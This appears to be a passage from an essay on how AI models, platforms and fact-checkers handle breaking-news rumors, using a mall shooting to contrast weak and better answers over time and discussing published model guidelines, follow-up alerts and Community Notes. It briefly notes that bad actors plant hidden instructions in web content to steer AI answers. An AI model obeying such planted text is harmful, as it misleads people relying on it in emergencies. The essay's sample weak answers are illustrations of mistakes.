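At 2:10 p.m. the assistant finds one official post, from 2:06, in which the city's police say that officers are responding to gunfire and tell people to stay away. It also finds twelve posts about a second gunman. One is from a shopper who heard shots from the parking garage, ten are copies of hers, and the last gives no source. A weak answer would be:

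> Yes, multiple reports indicate a second shooter in the parking garage. Police are responding.

The "multiple reports" come down to one shopper, who heard shots and did not see who fired them. This answer could make people avoid the garage when it is their safest way out. A flat "no" would be just as careless, because the police have not said how many people are shooting. A better answer would be:

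> If you are at the mall, get out if you have a safe route. Otherwise hide, lock the door and silence your phone. Nobody has confirmed a second shooter. At 2:06 p.m. police said officers were responding to gunfire and told people to stay away. One shopper says she heard shots from the parking garage, but that could have been an echo. Ask again in ten minutes, or check the police department's page.

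The assistant should give the advice without first asking whether the person is at the mall. Someone at home would lose only a few seconds reading it.

By 5 p.m. there is more to go on. At a briefing at 4:40, the police chief said that officers had arrested one man, had found no sign of a second shooter and were still searching the building. People in the surrounding streets remain under an order to stay indoors. A television station, citing an unnamed officer, reports that police have detained a second man, and thousands of posts give what they claim is his name. A weak answer would be:

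> No. Police have caught the gunman, and the area is safe.

The chief said neither of these things. "No sign so far" has become "no", and the assistant has lifted an order that the police have kept in force. A good answer keeps the chief's limits and leaves out the rumored name:

> Police have not found a second shooter, but they are still searching. At 4:40 p.m. the police chief said officers had arrested one man. Channel 6, citing an unnamed officer, reports that police have detained a second man. Police have not said whether he is a suspect. The order to stay indoors is still in force around the mall. The next briefing is at 6 p.m.

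On Monday afternoon the police say that security footage shows only one gunman. The second man they detained was a mall guard who had drawn his gun, and they released him on Saturday evening. Reporters from the local newspaper have watched the footage and interviewed the guard. This time, a weak answer can be too cautious:

> Reports of a second shooter remain unconfirmed. The situation is still developing.

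An assistant that retrieved Saturday's articles could easily write this. It would have been a passable answer on Saturday, but by Monday it keeps a dead rumor alive and leaves an innocent guard under suspicion. The assistant should now be plain:

> No. Police said on Monday that security footage shows only one gunman. The second man they detained was a mall guard, and they released him on Saturday evening. Reporters from the local newspaper also watched the footage and saw one gunman.

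If the footage had shown a second gunman, Monday's answer would have begun with "Yes", and Saturday's two good answers would still have been the right ones to give at the time. The confident "yes" at 2:10 would have been correct, but only by luck.

### What developers publish

The Model Spec is a long public document that describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, though the models may fall short of it. OpenAI calls it a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

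The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) advises models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit the more harm a wrong answer could do. In one example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved reply mentions reports, adds a possible reason and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects a reply that states the reason as fact and one that dismisses everything as speculation. This guidance is close to separating what is confirmed, reported and unknown.

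OpenAI also instructs its models to leave out inessential details they are unsure about. This instruction should have stopped ChatGPT from giving a date and a street in Tel Aviv for a fire in Glasgow, if the model could detect its own uncertainty.

The same version ranks answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order seems sensible, but its effect depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, and the model's answer has probability *p* of being right. A confident answer then averages 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) points, and a hedged one *p* − (1 − *p*). The confident answer scores higher whenever *p* is above 0.5, so a model with these values would confidently announce a second gunman even if its estimated probability of one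 was only slightly above 50 percent.

In an emergency, a confident mistake can do far more harm. If the penalty for one is 20 points instead of 2, the model should be confident only when *p* is above 95 percent, and should hedge between 50 and 95 percent. OpenAI gives no such numbers, but it also demands extra caution when the stakes are high. An assistant can also avoid part of the problem by answering a slightly different question. For example, it may not know whether there is a second gunman, but it can say confidently that police have not confirmed one.

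OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, so some of this wording may have changed. According to its release notes, an update of August 18, 2026 clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The word "unsupported" is useful in crises because it covers claims that may still prove true, such as the premise of a question about "the second gunman" ten minutes after the shooting.

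Anthropic publishes the core of its system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the November 9 version instructs Claude neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after May 2026 that it can't verify without a search. If newer information may exist, Claude should say so and direct the person to web search. An assistant that followed this instruction would not have said "That didn't happen" about Maduro's capture.

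In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. Because this happened after Claude's training data ends, Anthropic put the facts into the same prompt and specified that Claude should not deny the suspension. A company can do this for news about its own products, but it can't write a notice for every earthquake and shooting.

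Anthropic's rule for children's medicine would be a good model for emergency warnings. Under that rule, if Claude can search, it should find the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it should give no dose from memory and refer the person to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. Similarly, an assistant asked about a tsunami warning could look up the warning center's current notice, or send the person to the center's page if it can't find the notice. The published prompt has no such rule for warnings and no rule about naming suspects.

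Anthropic may have relevant rules that it doesn't publish. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Claude describing its instructions as the published core followed by further blocks, including guidelines for web search and citations. A model's description of its own prompt doesn't prove that these blocks exist, but if they do, most rules for breaking news would belong in them.

Google shows news stories instead of AI summaries for some queries about breaking news. This avoids the mistakes a model makes when it combines sources. But the user gets no warning if her question assumes something nobody has confirmed, and the headlines may repeat the same rumor.

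xAI's instructions to its chatbot, Grok, have produced a mixed record. Mantzarlis notes that even X's head of product has corrected Grok in public.

### Follow-up messages

An answer that is correct at 2:10 p.m. can be out of date by 5, and the person who asked may never ask again. OpenAI's Spec calls for a model to acknowledge a significant error immediately, but that doesn't help a user who has already closed the chat. Like Chicago's operators, an assistant could offer to get back in touch by asking, "Do you want a message if police confirm or rule out a second shooter?"

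To send users updates to earlier answers, the company would have to keep a record of who asked about what for at least a few days. Users should therefore have to opt in, and the company should delete the record afterwards. It should send a message only when a fact that affects the earlier answer has changed, or people will learn to ignore the messages. During a shooting, the messages should arrive silently, because a buzzing phone can reveal where somebody is hiding.

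The company should make one exception to the opt-in rule and try to reach everyone who received a false all-clear from its assistant. On X, Grok could post a correction under each of its wrong replies. Many readers would still miss the corrections, judging by the WestJet rumor. Accounts that had spread that rumor posted corrections, but users retweeted them far less than the original claims.

### Telling responders what people are asking

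WestJet learned of the hijacking rumor because an employee happened to see it at home. Companies that run assistants could give responders earlier notice by telling them how many people are asking about each claim. Mantzarlis describes a public precedent, a dashboard that Indicator built to track the posts with the most English-language requests for a Grok fact-check. It shows the number of requests for each post, Grok's typical reply and whether anyone has proposed or attached a Community Note. He thinks a high number of requests is a good sign that a post contains either viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim.

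An emergency service needs to know about both true and false rumors. If 400 people in one district ask within ten minutes whether their tap water is poisoned, the water company should tell them what it knows, whether or not the rumor turns out to be true.

The police visit to a church group in Los Angeles shows how sharing data about users' questions could go wrong. Companies should share only totals that cover large areas and exceed some minimum number, without names or the wording of questions. Police should never send officers anywhere because of the totals alone.

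The totals can also be misleading. Some requests are rhetorical, and worried people far away may outnumber those in danger. A group could flood an assistant with questions to push a false claim up the list. Publishing the list during an attack might spread the rumors, as critics said of the wartime rumor clinics, so responders should get it before the public does.

Responders also need help judging reports. Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026), in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, applied a language model to more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes. The model received each post along with the US Geological Survey's estimate of the earthquake's impact at the post's location. It then rated the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and gave a confidence score for that rating from 0 to 100.

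The second number, the model's confidence, helps prevent surprising reports from being thrown out. If somebody writes that a school has collapsed in a town where the official estimate implies light damage, a low plausibility score alone might lead responders to ignore the post. If the model's confidence is also low, they can send someone to look. Douglas and colleagues do not treat the official estimate as the truth, because damage can vary locally and reports can arrive late. The method would be harder to use for a shooting, since no agency publishes an expected number of gunmen to compare reports against.

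### Letting assistants find the fact-checks

During the first 40 days of the 2026 war, Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations, and Grok used its work in hundreds of replies. ASL19 recommends that fact-checkers make sure AI search services can reach their sites. Fact-checkers can also add ClaimReview, a standard set of labels in a page's code that identifies the claim and the fact-check of it. Without these labels, an assistant might mistake a rumor quoted in an article's first paragraph for the article's conclusion.

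ASL19 also warns that bad actors already plant content and hidden instructions to steer AI answers. They could copy the labels too, so an assistant has to check who published a fact-check before relying on it.

Fact-checkers that give assistants open access to their work may lose money if they depend on visitors for donations or advertising, because assistants often give people the finding without sending them to the page. Assistants should at least name and link to the fact-checker. AI companies could also pay for the work, which would give organizations that block assistants a reason to stop.

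### Displaying confirmations in public

On X, a Community Note that confirms a post can't appear under it, even if the note is well supported. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in Wack and Warren's sample, more than a quarter of the notes on those posts, and X displayed none of them. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6 percent versus 50.0 percent).

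X stopped assigning a status to confirming notes in March 2022, saying raters often found them unhelpful because the tweet did not need a note. This explanation looks weak, because in the 2022 data raters gave that reason in only 11.2 percent of their "not helpful" ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4 percent for notes that called a post misleading. X later resumed rating confirming notes but still does not let them earn the "Helpful" status needed for display. It says it plans to make them eligible.

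Professional fact-checkers rarely publish confirmations either. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8 percent of the claims in a large collection of fact-checks were rated true. For Wisconsin Watch, whose reporters answer readers' questions with a yes or a no, the figure was 73.7 percent. Fact-checkers who start from people's questions may therefore confirm a far larger share of claims than those who look for falsehoods.

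Public confirmations also carry risks. A note that confirms one fact may make readers trust a post that is misleading as a whole, and a claim that was true at 2 p.m. may be false by 4 p.m. Readers might also start to doubt true posts that have no note. X could begin with official warnings, because the issuing agency can verify them and each confirmation can expire with its warning. A note under a neighbor's post could read: "The county issued this evacuation order at 3:10 p.m. It is still in force."
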